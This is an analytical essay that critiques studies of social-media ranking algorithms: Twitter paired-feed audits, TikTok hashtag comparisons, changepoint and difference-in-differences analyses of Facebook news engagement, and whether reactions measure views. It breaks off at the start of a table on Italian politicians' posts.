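Outsiders cannot assign Twitter's users to groups, but they can collect two feeds from the same person. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline while hiding them from view. At the same moment, the researchers used Twitter's API to collect the ten latest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. On average, only 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both sets.

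Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and if it was political, they also judged its leaning and any hostility towards the other side. Finally, they answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Some people took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

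An earlier version of the paper gives some of the results as percentages of political tweets, which are easy to convert into amplification:

| Political tweets that ... | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| expressed anger | 52% | 62% | +19% |
| expressed hostility to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% | +21% |
| came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% | +4% |
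| came from the other side | 11% | 16% | +45% |

The last two rows do not fit the idea that ranking isolates people from their opponents. The ranked feed showed participants more tweets from both sides than the chronological feed did, and the increase was larger for the other side. But participants felt worse about their opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed, by 0.17 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, since the unit is how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. The largest effect was on the anger that tweet authors expressed, at 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets.

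A chronological baseline leaves open whether people wanted the angrier tweets. Perhaps they follow a commentator for the rants and would happily skip the holiday photos. The survey answers allowed Milli and colleagues to test this. Participants rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments, which the paper cites, had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent and stated wishes therefore point in different directions for politics. (The extra time may also explain part of the amplification that Huszár and colleagues found for every party.)

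The researchers also built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets the participant had said they most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, so the ranking amplified angry content relative to this baseline too. But most of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the participant's opponents stayed about as common. Using stated preferences as the standard means accepting that many people apparently want to hear less from those they disagree with.

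This third feed is a rough approximation. Each participant had rated about 18 different tweets, allowing for the overlap, so picking ten meant keeping more than half, and the ranking had already selected many of the candidates. A platform choosing from thousands of posts by users' stated wishes might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users as a whole, and answering questions about 20 tweets in a row is very different from scrolling through them. The study also captures only single moments, so randomised experiments are needed to test whether such feeds change attitudes over months.

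### Why right-leaning accounts gained

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to compare kinds of account. It matched the 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of them were shown each account in each feed. It classified accounts by who followed them. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the ranked feed and left-leaning accounts lost it, in the feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

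Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, gained the most, appearing in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. News organisations were among the biggest losers, with the Associated Press falling from 52 feeds to 12. This order uses differences in the number of feeds, and ratios would give a different one. Musk's 85 extra feeds are an amplification of 90%, while the conservative duo Hodgetwins' 39 extra feeds, from 11 to 50, are an amplification of about 355%.

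Efstratiou and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to 2,667 accounts to see which features were associated with a gain. The features included each account's political leaning, its verification status, how often it posted political or "agitating" tweets, and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it since buying the company. Attention from Musk had the largest positive association, and posting agitating tweets was also associated with gains. Once the model accounted for the other features, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones.

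The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably benefited from how they behaved and from Musk's attention, rather than from their politics. That is plausible, but left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones in the model. Musk had also interacted with 17% of the right-leaning accounts but only 4% of the left-leaning ones, so holding his attention constant removes one of the ways the right may have gained. Right-leaning accounts did gain compared with a chronological feed, but not compared with neutral accounts that posted in a similar way and had the same attention from Musk. The first comparison is the relevant one for a user wondering why the feed looks so conservative. The second is more useful to someone who suspects that Twitter's software rewarded accounts for their party, although a statistical association cannot settle that question.

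### TikTok against Instagram

In all these studies, researchers had at least some record of what the ranking put in people's feeds. But the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) had only the number of posts under hashtags, the searchable labels that users add to their posts. The institute, which works with Rutgers University, compared TikTok's counts with a baseline from Instagram to test whether TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, suppressed subjects that the Chinese government dislikes.

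From 8 to 12 December 2023, the institute's analysts looked up how many posts Instagram and TikTok each had under 60 hashtags. Based on user numbers, they expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for every TikTok post, although the report's own figures of about 2 billion and 1.5 billion users give a ratio of 1.3. The actual ratio was 2.2 for pop culture hashtags and 2.6 for those about American politics. It was 8.5 for hashtags supporting Ukraine, 11.1 for the Uyghurs, 15.3 for Taiwan and 37.7 for Tibet. Hashtags supporting Kashmir had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok as on Instagram. The institute saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the interests of the Chinese government.

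Paul Matzko objected in a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that these were all-time totals. Instagram opened in 2010 and TikTok reached international users in 2017, so topics people discussed mainly before 2017 will look scarce on TikTok. He pointed to surges of American interest in Tibet in April 2008 and December 2016, although the first came before Instagram existed. He also objected that the platforms' users differed in age. The largest age group among American TikTok users was 10 to 19, compared with 25 to 34 on Instagram. People who were students during the 2008 unrest in Tibet are probably more likely to post about it than people who were babies at the time.

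Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* added that the ratio of Instagram to TikTok posts varied widely among the supposedly normal hashtags. It was 19.4 for #Potus, higher than for the Uyghurs or Taiwan, but only 0.6 for #Trump2024. This fits the objection about age, since people were using #Potus long before #Trump2024.

But the platforms' different ages do not fully explain the gap. If people had posted at a steady rate, Instagram's 13 years against TikTok's six would roughly double the ratio, and the pop-culture hashtags would show the same doubling. For the Tibet ratio to reach 37.7, interest in Tibet would have to be far more concentrated in the years before TikTok, or among older users, than interest in pop stars. The critics made this plausible but did not measure it. Their argument about dates is also weaker for Ukraine, since much of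 the posting presumably followed Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

A more basic problem is that the number of posts under a hashtag measures what people posted, not what they saw. TikTok had said that #standwithIsrael had 68% more views per video in the United States than #freePalestine, though it may have had fewer videos. Post counts are still relevant, because suppression could discourage people from posting about a subject. But even a perfectly matched comparison couldn't show whether TikTok was suppressing the subject, Instagram was amplifying it, or the two platforms' users cared about different things.

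The institute answered that the pattern was too clear to ignore or to attribute easily to organic causes, according to NBC News' *TikTok's content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government*. Reason asked the researchers about the launch dates but had received no reply when it published. The institute had one good reply to TikTok, that it had copied its method from a letter in which the company used hashtag counts to defend itself against accusations of bias against Israel. When TikTok later called the study debunked, a Canadian MP made the same point to the company, according to openparliament.ca.

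Matzko suggested repeating the comparison for a period when both platforms existed. TikTok soon made such a comparison much harder. In January 2024, the Macau Daily Times reported, the company restricted the tool that the Network Contagion Research Institute had used, so that people could search only the top 100 hashtags in each industry. TikTok said that some people had misused the tool to draw inaccurate conclusions. The institute complained that nobody could now replicate its findings. In *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (2025), researchers from Rutgers and the institute call the hashtag study preliminary and instead record what the platforms show to newly created accounts.

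## Can a time series of page data reveal a change in the algorithm?

In June 2026, Facebook views of posts by The Pacific Newsroom, a volunteer-run news service for the Pacific islands, fell by about 70%, although it had not changed what it published or how often. It had only its own earlier figures for comparison. In Devpolicy's *Are social media algorithms killing Pacific news?* (2026), the news service's co-editor, Sue Ahearn, suspects that Meta changed its ranking but concedes that none of the outlets with similar losses can prove it.

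The textbook way to study a fall like this is an interrupted time series. The researcher fits a trend to the weeks before a known change, extends it past the change, and measures how far the later weeks depart from it:

log(reactions in week t) = a + b × t + c × after + d × after × (weeks since the change)

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so c is the sudden jump and d is the change in slope. The method needs the date of the change, which platforms often don't disclose. Researchers can deal with this by searching the series for the dates at which it shifts, which is called changepoint detection. Another weakness is that c includes the effect of anything else that happened around that date. To address this, researchers can subtract the shift in a group of pages that the algorithm change didn't apply to, which is called difference-in-differences.

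### Forty news outlets over nine years

In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) used both tools on an unusually long record. They collected 5,243,302 posts that 40 American news outlets had published between 1 January 2016 and 13 February 2025, along with almost 7.9 billion reactions. For comparison, they added 396,468 posts by 21 non-news pages, including Walmart, Netflix, Wendy's and the National Football League. They examined what happened after February 2021, when Facebook announced that it would test ways of showing people less political content. Meta extended the policy in steps and announced its end in January 2025. Few of the posts came with view counts, so they used reactions as a stand-in for exposure.

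Reaction counts are awkward to average. Most posts get few, an occasional one gets hundreds of thousands, and the outlets differ enormously in output. (*Business Insider* posted 498,367 times and the magazine *Quillette* 5,998 times.) Talaga and colleagues therefore used a negative binomial mixed model. The negative binomial is a distribution for counts that vary much more widely than their average would suggest. "Mixed" means that the model combines levels it estimates freely with deviations it treats as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero:

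log(expected reactions to a post) = level for the outlet's quality tier in that period + the outlet's usual deviation + its deviation in that period + the day's deviation

The quality tiers are three groups of outlets, sorted by expert ratings of reliability. The model weights the tiers equally, so its results describe a typical post by a typical outlet rather than the total for all 40 outlets.

The researchers derived the periods from the data. They first estimated each outlet's expected reactions for each day, divided them by the outlet's average, and combined the results into a weekly series for all the outlets. They used a second series to track how much reactions varied from post to post. They then ran a program called BEAST, which tries many ways of dividing the two series into flat or sloping segments at least 13 weeks long and estimates the probability of a break in each week. After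 1,000 runs, they kept the dates where the average probability of a break within two weeks either way was at least 50%. These 11 changepoints divide the nine years into 12 periods.

| Changepoint | Reactions per news post, before and after | Event that the researchers consider the likeliest cause | When the event came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2016 | 2,043 → 3,253 | Presidential election | 141 days later |
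| 6 March 2017 | 3,253 → 1,963 | Donald Trump's inauguration | 45 days earlier |
| 19 March 2018 | 1,963 → 1,551 | Facebook favours friends over pages | 67 days earlier |
| 13 April 2020 | 1,551 → 2,397 | Presidential election | 204 days later |
| 1 March 2021 | 2,397 → 1,965 | First tests of showing less political content | 19 days earlier |
| 26 July 2021 | 1,965 → 1,793 | Wider tests | 36 days later |
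| 11 April 2022 | 1,793 → 1,185 | Still wider tests, then full introduction in July | 43 days later (the tests) |
| 31 October 2022 | 1,185 → 845 | None found | |
| 26 June 2023 | 845 → 520 | Limit on political posts in a row; news ban in Canada | 67 days earlier; 36 days later |
| 1 April 2024 | 520 → 633 | Presidential election | 218 days later |
| 9 December 2024 | 633 → 1,193 | Meta announces the end of the policy | 29 days later |

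Reactions to a typical news post fell by 78% from the peak around the 2020 election to the low point of 2023–24. They fell by 86% for outlets in the low-quality tier, 65% for the middle tier and 79% for the high-quality tier. Reactions to non-news posts rose by 78% over the same period. Reactions to news posts nearly doubled after December 2024, but only to half their 2020 level.

The 40 outlets' total reactions fell by about 70% between 2021 and 2024. This figure comes from multiplying the yearly averages by the numbers of posts, so the fall is not an artefact of the model. It also does not depend on starting from a peak, because the fall is still 66% when measured from the two quieter years before April 2020. It is harder to show that Meta's ranking caused the fall.

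### Do the breaks match the announcements?

Talaga and colleagues looked for causes of the changepoints in their own list of 399 changes that Facebook and Meta announced between 2016 and 2025. They argue that the changepoints before 2021 mostly coincide with political events, and those after 2021 mostly with changes to the feed. But 399 announcements in nine years is about one every eight days, so about seven would fall within a month of any date. Finding an announcement near a changepoint is therefore no evidence that the two are connected.

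Most of the 399 steps have nothing to do with news. One is about new account settings, for example, and another is about Amazon land listings on Facebook Marketplace. A fairer test would count only the steps that concern news or political content. The list has about eleven main dates for such steps from February 2021 on, and the windows from two months before each date to two months after it cover about 70% of the days until the data end. Six of the seven changepoints in those years fall inside these windows. If seven dates were picked at random, at least six would fall inside them about one time in three.

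The order of events is also a problem. The April 2022 break came before both of the steps that are supposed to explain it, and even the latest date in its margin of error, 22 May, is two days before the first step. The researchers reply that a platform may introduce a change well before or after announcing it, and that users may take time to adjust. This is reasonable, since Meta had been running tests for more than a year by then, but it also makes the matching very flexible. Three of the changepoints are matched to elections that came between four and a half and seven months later. One of these changepoints, in June 2016, came only nine days before a major change to the feed. The researchers chose the election because reactions had risen, whereas the new ranking was supposed to reduce content from pages. That is probably right, but if rises are attributed to politics and falls to the algorithm,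 the matching can't also be used to test whether the algorithm caused the falls.

Talaga and colleagues picked their dates because the series moved there, then tested whether reactions differed before and after those dates. A search for the largest jumps will find some in any sufficiently noisy series, so p-values such as 0.020 for April 2022 and 0.003 for June 2023 make the evidence look stronger than it is. A researcher could avoid this problem by fixing the dates in advance, but would then have to trust Meta's dates.

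### News against Walmart and the NFL

The comparison with non-news pages deals with causes that would affect every page, such as people spending less time on Facebook. Talaga and colleagues use a multiplicative version of difference-in-differences, a ratio of ratios:

effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (non-news after ÷ non-news before)

A value of 1 means that the two groups changed by the same percentage. At the April 2022 changepoint, news fell to 0.66 times its previous level and non-news rose to 1.49 times its previous level, so the effect is 0.66 ÷ 1.49 = 0.44, a 56% fall in news relative to non-news. At the mid-2023 changepoint, the effect is 0.43. The difference between the groups is statistically significant only at these two changepoints. Around half of each effect comes from the rise in non-news (on the log scale, where the two parts add up). At the April 2022 changepoint, neither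 the fall in news nor the rise in non-news is significant by itself in this model.

From peak to trough, the formula gives 0.22 ÷ 1.78 = 0.12, an 88% fall. This larger figure is the study's causal estimate. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Meta's policy, reactions to news would have risen by 78%, the same percentage as reactions to Walmart, Netflix and the NFL.

Nobody can observe what news would have done without a change in the algorithm, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together beforehand. The ratios of ratios for the four period-to-period steps between 2016 and early 2021 were 1.43, 0.88, 0.72 and 1.29. A joint test of whether all four equal 1 gave a chi-squared of 3.88 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.42), which means that if the trends were parallel, differences at least this large would turn up 42% of the time. For the later periods, chi-squared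 was 102.74.

A high p-value can mean that the trends were parallel or that the test was too weak to tell. The margins of error suggest the second. The interval around 1.43 runs from 0.69 to 2.99, so at the first step news could have lost almost a third relative to non-news or nearly tripled. The other three intervals are about as wide in proportion, and at the third step, for example, the range runs from 0.35 to 1.50. Five million posts don't help much, because what limits precision is the number of pages. Each page wanders away from the path of its group from period to period, and the model puts one standard deviation of this wandering at 0.66 on the log scale, a factor of about 1.9. With 40 news pages and 21 others, the standard error of one step is therefore roughly

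√(2 × 0.66² × (1/40 + 1/21)) ≈ 0.25

which agrees with the errors that Talaga and colleagues report. Suppose that non-news pages had been steadily gaining on news before 2021, by an amount that added up to 78% over the five periods. With errors of this size, the test would have detected the drift only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detection, non-news would have had to more than double relative to news. The test therefore rules out wild divergence before 2021, but not a drift as large as the later rise in non-news.

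### Where did the extra reactions to non-news come from?

A comparison group should be unaffected by the treatment, but posts compete for space in a feed. If Facebook removes news, other posts take its place, and the comparison pages may benefit. This is called interference, and it makes the formula count part of the effect twice, as a loss to news and as a gain to the comparison pages.

To see how large the double counting could be, suppose a feed has 100 slots. News fills 10, pages like Walmart's and the NFL's fill 10, and posts from friends, groups and everyone else fill 80. A 78% cut in news frees 7.8 slots. If the other posts share them in proportion, 90 slots become 97.8 and each kind of content gains about 9%, so refilled slots would account for only a small part of the 78% rise in non-news. They would account for all of it only if all 7.8 slots went to brands, sports and entertainment,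 taking those pages from 10 slots to 17.8. With proportional sharing, they could account for the full rise only if news had filled half the feed before the cut, and Meta has always said that news is a small part of what people see.

Interference on this scale barely changes the result. Removing the 9% reduces the rise in non-news from 78% to about 64% and the estimated fall in news from 88% to 87%.

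The remaining rise matters much more, because its cause is unknown. If people were reacting more to posts in general, news would have shared in the increase and 87% is about right. If something favoured entertainment in particular, news would not have shared in the increase, and the fair figure is 78% or less. A good candidate, which the researchers themselves list, is Meta's worldwide launch of Reels, its short videos, on Facebook on 22 February 2022, seven weeks before the April changepoint. A feed with more video from unfamiliar accounts would probably suit Netflix and the NBA better than the *Financial Times*. This would also be a change in ranking, so it would be correct to conclude from page data that the feed had begun to disfavour news, but wrong to attribute that to the policy on political content.

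The non-news pages' reactions also fluctuated before 2021. Their average per post fell from 5,704 in 2016 to 3,134 in 2018, then rose to 5,202 by 2020. These pages belong to 21 restaurants, shops, streaming services and sports leagues, and their reactions can change for reasons specific to those organizations. Early in the pandemic, for example, many of them had little to post about.

### The researchers' replies

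Talaga and colleagues anticipated several rival explanations and collected outside data on them.

The 40 outlets posted no less in total in 2024 (about 604,000 posts) than in 2021 (about 597,000), although the middle tier cut back by about a quarter and the low-quality tier increased its output by more than a third. The researchers also found almost no correlation between weekly posts and weekly reactions, with r below 0.1 in every tier. They take this as a sign that outside events did not drive the reactions. This is weak evidence, because events can make people react more without making outlets post more. That seems to have happened in 2016, when reactions per post rose by 59% in the study's data.

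People leaving Facebook or losing interest in news is unlikely to explain the 78% fall. The number of American Facebook users was growing, and the share of Americans who got news there rose from 28% to 32% between 2021 and 2025. In surveys, interest in news dropped by only 7% to 10%. The measurement company comScore recorded only a slight decline in visitors to the websites of some of the outlets, and other social platforms kept sending publishers a fairly stable number of readers while Facebook sent far fewer. These figures don't rule out a change in what people did on Facebook itself, since people who still read the news elsewhere might have come to Facebook increasingly for videos.

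The best of the replies is the recovery in 2025, since the effect of a treatment should end when someone withdraws it. Reactions also don't usually nearly double after an election. In 2016 and 2020 they rose months before the vote, while in 2024 they had risen only modestly by then. If the platform relaxed the ranking, that would explain this well.

But the evidence for the recovery is weaker than the near-doubling suggests. The changepoint comes four weeks before Meta's announcement, although its margin of error includes the announcement date. The data end five weeks after the announcement, during a very eventful start to Trump's second term, and at the start of his first term in 2017, reactions stayed high until early March. The study's main causal method puts the rise in news relative to non-news at a factor of 1.74, with an interval from 0.83 to 3.66, which is not statistically significant.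 The researchers also describe the recovery as confined to low- and medium-quality outlets, but they estimate nearly equal increases for the low tier (61%) and the high tier (57%), and only the middle tier's 166% increase is significant.

Meta's announcements matter more than any of these statistics. The company said publicly that it was reducing political content, first in tests and then for everyone, which establishes that the policy existed but not how much difference it made. Reactions to news fell by about three quarters, and ranking was very likely responsible for a large part of that. The data can't show how much of the fall came from the policy, the growth of video or the drop in news after an exceptionally newsy year, so the 88% figure can't be taken as the policy's effect.

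### One change in 2018, many answers

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts from friends and family over those from pages, and publishers expected a disaster. Because the change has a known date and many researchers have studied it, it shows how much a study's answer depends on the outcome it measures and the comparison it makes.

In Talaga and colleagues' data, reactions to news fell by 21% around that time, but the drop was not statistically significant. Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe (2021), in *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution*, followed 32 Australian outlets through 2,082,804 posts from 2014 to 2020. For each page, they dropped the best-performing and worst-performing quarters of its posts, averaged the rest over 30 days and divided by the level in early 2017. News sharing declined, and the outlets that had built their business on social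 media collapsed, but the effect of the 2018 change was diffuse, with no clear break. They had no comparison group and declined to draw causal conclusions, attributing the fluctuations to a mix of user habits, ranking changes and newsroom strategies. They also declined to treat engagement as a measure of how many people saw a post.

Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, measured something publishers care about more directly, the visits that Facebook sent to 136 news sites from August 2017 to March 2018. Their comparison was the visits that Twitter sent to the same sites, which allows for days when a site simply had bigger stories. After the January change, visits from Facebook fell by about 4% relative to Twitter, with a margin of error running from a fall of 19% to a rise of 14%. A less famous change a month earlier, in which Facebook demoted posts that beg for likes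 and shares, coincided with a fall of 14%, significant only at the 10% level. (One passage of the paper gives 24%, an arithmetic slip.)

Chiou and Tucker check for parallel trends by comparing just two months, October and November 2017. Facebook's visits fell by about 20% relative to Twitter's between those months, before either change. The drop was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the effect they attribute to the demotion of begging posts, so it is hard to see why they call it reassuring.

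Researchers who looked at politics found larger shifts. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a Bayesian structural time-series model to forecast what would have happened without the change. This forecast, called a "synthetic control", is built from past trends, seasonal patterns and other series that predict the outcome. The study estimated an immediate, very large and lasting increase in the political share of posts in people's feeds, apparently because the change removed so many non-political posts by pages. Political posts could therefore make up more of the feed even though news pages gained nothing.

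Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, compared the pages of local party organisations. Facebook users shared posts by local Republican parties 1,684,586 times in the first half of 2019, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022). They shared posts by local Democratic parties half as many times, although those parties had posted more often. The gap opened in the autumn of 2018, and nothing similar happened on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022).

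The Twitter comparison helps rule out causes that would have shown up on both platforms. But the shift came in autumn 2018, during the midterm election season, and the two platforms attract different people, so a burst of enthusiasm among older Republicans might have appeared only on Facebook. The shift also came more than half a year after the algorithm change. Reuning said that without access to the algorithm, the team could not say what caused the shift, only that it was specific to Facebook, affected many local parties and fitted the timing others had reported.

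Another approach treats the whole history of algorithm changes as a time series. McNally and Bastos (2025), in *The News Feed is not a Black Box*, built a timeline of ranking updates from Facebook's announcements, industry research and leaks, and compared it with engagement on a million *Guardian* articles. They concluded that the updates affected hard news more than opinion, lifestyle, sport or arts. An earlier version, McNally and Bastos (2022), in *Auditing Facebook Algorithms*, describes the method in more detail. They rated each update as high or low impact and as good, bad or neutral for trusted news. They then used a Granger causality test to check whether the ratings helped to predict later engagement better than past engagement alone. The ratings improved the predictions for news, with p below 0.0327, but not for the other four kinds of article.

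That result is fragile. With five tests, at least one will reach this level by chance about 15% of the time, and a Granger test shows only that one series helps to predict another. The same paper found that most of the unusual days in the news series fell in June 2016, and it links them to Facebook's decision to rank friends and family higher, announced on 29 June. But Britain had voted to leave the European Union six days before the announcement, and that was surely the bigger reason for unusual engagement with a British newspaper.

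### Elon Musk's account in July 2024

All the difficulties of these studies are greater when the "treated" group is a single person. On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a rally, and shortly afterwards Elon Musk endorsed Trump on X. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) noticed that Musk's posts then became much more popular. They used a changepoint method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far a series has strayed from its average and places a break where that total turns sharply. They found a break on the day of the endorsement.

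They then compared Musk with a set of prominent political accounts, from 1 January to 25 October 2024. Their percentages can go through the same ratio of ratios that Talaga and colleagues used:

| Average per post | Musk | Other accounts | Musk relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports the result for views differently, as a boost of about 6.4 million views per post independent of the rise in the other accounts, or "in other words" 138%. These figures measure different things, because the 138% is Musk's entire increase, with nothing subtracted for the general rise. Before the break, Musk's posts averaged about 4.4 million more views than the others. Together with the percentages in the table, this implies that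 Musk's average rose from about 4.8 million views to 11.4 million, and that of the others from about 340,000 to 530,000. Subtracting the others' increase from Musk's gives the reported 6.4 million.

The choice between subtracting and dividing matters a lot here. If Musk's views had grown by 57% like everyone else's, each post would have gained about 2.7 million views, and subtraction would still have shown a "boost" of 2.5 million, only because Musk's audience was so large to begin with. Parallel trends in view counts and parallel trends in percentages are different assumptions, and both can hold only if the groups start at the same level or do not change. Percentages make more sense for accounts this unequal in size, and they give a relative gain of about 52%.

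This gain may have causes other than X's ranking. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* points out that Graham and Andrejevic's paper never mentions the assassination attempt on Trump, a surprising omission given that the break falls on the same day. The attempt would probably have drawn people to X for news, and to Musk's account because he had just endorsed Trump. Eight days later Joe Biden withdrew from the race, and Musk campaigned for Trump until November. Comparing Musk with other political accounts controls for the general rise in interest but not for the growth in Musk's own political importance.

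A second part of the study compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones, using 56,184 posts. It found a break on 14 July, after which the Republican accounts gained about 952,000 views, but retweets showed no significant difference between the parties. The groups are poorly matched because the Democrats were all politicians or party leaders, while the Republicans were commentators and Donald Trump Jr. Graham and Andrejevic also could not be sure they had collected every post, because X limited access to its data.

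A single event can move such a series without any change to the software. On 20 December 2024, Musk wrote on X that only the far-right party AfD could save Germany. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) records a spike in engagement with posts by the party's leader, Alice Weidel, after Musk began to promote her. *Musk, X and the AfD*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, found that Weidel's follower count jumped at around the same date, while those of four rival politicians grew slowly and steadily. Musk's followers can see what he reposts under the existing rules. A changepoint test on Weidel's numbers would find a break, but Musk's promotion could be the cause.

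Suspicion about Musk's own account is still reasonable. Graham and Andrejevic recall that in early 2023 Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after one about the Super Bowl did worse than Biden's. Efstratiou and colleagues found that the ranked feed strongly favoured him that same month, and their evidence is better because it compares two feeds for the same person at the same time. For July 2024 there are only public counts, so the 52% gain could be due to X's engineers, Musk's new role in the campaign, or both.

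## Do reactions show how many people saw a post?

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, began tweeting a daily list of the ten link posts by American Facebook pages that drew the most engagement. Right-wing commentators usually dominated it. The list for 13 July 2021, reproduced by Nieman Lab, included four posts by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. The lists ranked posts by engagement rather than views, but they were easy to read as showing what Americans were seeing on Facebook.

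Roose's data came from CrowdTangle, which could not show how many people saw a post. It gave view counts only for videos uploaded to Facebook, according to *CrowdTangle Platform and API* (Garmur, King and colleagues, 2019). A week after the presidential election, Facebook's head of analytics responded publicly to Roose's lists in *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (Schultz, 2020). Schultz pointed out that the ranking uses more than engagement, including surveys asking whether a post was worth people's time. Schultz also published lists of the pages and news publishers that had reached the most people in the week before the election. They looked very different from Roose's, and Schultz concluded that engagement "does not predict reach."

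Part of the difference between Roose's and Schultz's lists came from choices unrelated to reach. Roose counted only posts with links. When Schultz ranked pages by engagement with all their posts, Joe Biden, Occupy Democrats and Donald Trump entered the top ten and Shapiro dropped out. One of Schultz's reach lists also ranked publishers' web domains instead of pages.

Outsiders couldn't check whether reactions showed how many people saw a post, because only Facebook's staff had reach data, as Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* (2021) noted. According to Roose's reporting, excerpted by Nieman Lab, executives checked the daily lists and found them accurate. Some proposed adding reach to CrowdTangle, but when its team tested the idea, false and misleading stories rose to the top of the reach lists too. Roose's *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (2021) reported that the company broke up the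 CrowdTangle team in April 2021. Later that year, Facebook began publishing quarterly reports on widely viewed content, apparently in response to Roose, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook transparency report turns out to be anything but*.

### When fewer reactions mean fewer views

For any set of pages in any week,

reactions = posts × views per post × reactions per view

This is true by definition, since the posts and the views cancel out. It separates what the pages did (posts), what appeared on screens (views per post) and how people responded (reactions per view, or the reaction rate). Dividing the figures for a later period by those for an earlier one gives the change in views:

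change in views per post = change in reactions per post ÷ change in reaction rate

A fall in reactions per post implies a fall in views per post unless the reaction rate, the share of views that lead to a reaction, fell by at least the same percentage. If reactions drop by 10%, a month of slightly duller posts could explain the whole drop. If they drop by 78%, as they did for American news outlets after 2020, views can have held steady only if the reaction rate fell from, say, 2% to 0.44%. That is hard to believe, so it is fairly safe to conclude that views fell, but how far they fell is uncertain. Views would have fallen by 85% if the reaction rate rose by half, and by 56% if it fell by half.

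The reaction rate also tends to change when the ranking changes, because a feed shows posts first to the people most likely to respond. Suppose a politician's post gets 1,000 views from keen supporters, who react 6% of the time, and 9,000 from everyone else, who react 1% of the time, for a total of 150 reactions. If the platform cuts the second group to 1,000 views, the total drops to 70. Views have then fallen by 80%, but reactions by 53%.

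### Italian politicians, 2021 to 2025

Researchers can now measure the reaction rate directly, because the Meta Content Library gives view counts. In *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, Giglietto (2026) used the library to study how Meta's policy of showing less political content affected Italian politicians. The data cover 2,529,933 Facebook posts by 901 accounts from 3 January 2021 to 23 November 2025. Of these accounts, 281 belong to members of parliament elected in both 2018 and 2022, 272 to members elected only in 2022, and 202 to prominent politicians outside parliament. The other 146 are pages and public figures that Giglietto calls extremist. They come from a list that other researchers compiled, and their main themes are distrust of institutions, criticism of Covid vaccines and opposition to elites.

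Giglietto looked for breaks in the weekly averages of the re-elected members because the same people posted throughout. He ran two changepoint programs on four series (views, reactions, shares and comments) and found 19 clusters of possible breaks. Both programs detected four of them. Giglietto merged two that were eight weeks apart, which left breaks in September 2021, January 2023 and March 2025.

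The table gives the re-elected members' averages per post in the four periods between the breaks. The rates follow from dividing Giglietto's averages.

| | Jan–Sep 2021 | Sep 2021–Dec 2022 | Jan 2023–Mar 2025 | Mar–Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 53,368 | 26,079 | 14,869 | 34,918 |
| Reactions | 948 | 669 | 397 | 1,200 |
| Shares | 156 | 82 | 44 | 142 |
| Comments | 227 | 140 | 111 | 370 |
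| Reactions per 1,000 views | 17.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Shares per 1,000 views | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Comments per 1,000 views | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.5 | 10.6 |

The politicians' views per post fell by 72% and then recovered to 65% of their original level. Reaction counts fell by 58% and then rose to 27% above their original level. Someone with only the reaction counts would have got the direction of both changes right, but would have wrongly concluded that views per post had risen above their original level, when they were still 35% below it.

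Estimating views from other kinds of engagement would have led to different conclusions. Shares fell by 72%, the same as views, but then recovered to 91% of their starting level. Comments fell by only 51% and ended 63% above where they started. A researcher who compared shares with views in 2023 would have had good reason to use shares as a proxy, but two years later the resulting estimates would have been badly wrong.

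The example of the keen supporters could explain why the reaction rate rose as views fell up to 2023, but it doesn't by itself explain why the rate rose further in 2025, when the posts reached more people. Meta had announced a "more personalized approach" in which people who want political content see more of it, so the additional views may have come mostly from people who enjoy reacting to politicians. Politicians may also have posted different things, or Italians may have become more easily excited by politics. The averages can't distinguish these possibilities.

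### The Italian breaks and Meta's dates

| Break | Range of detected dates | Change in views per post | Nearest relevant announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
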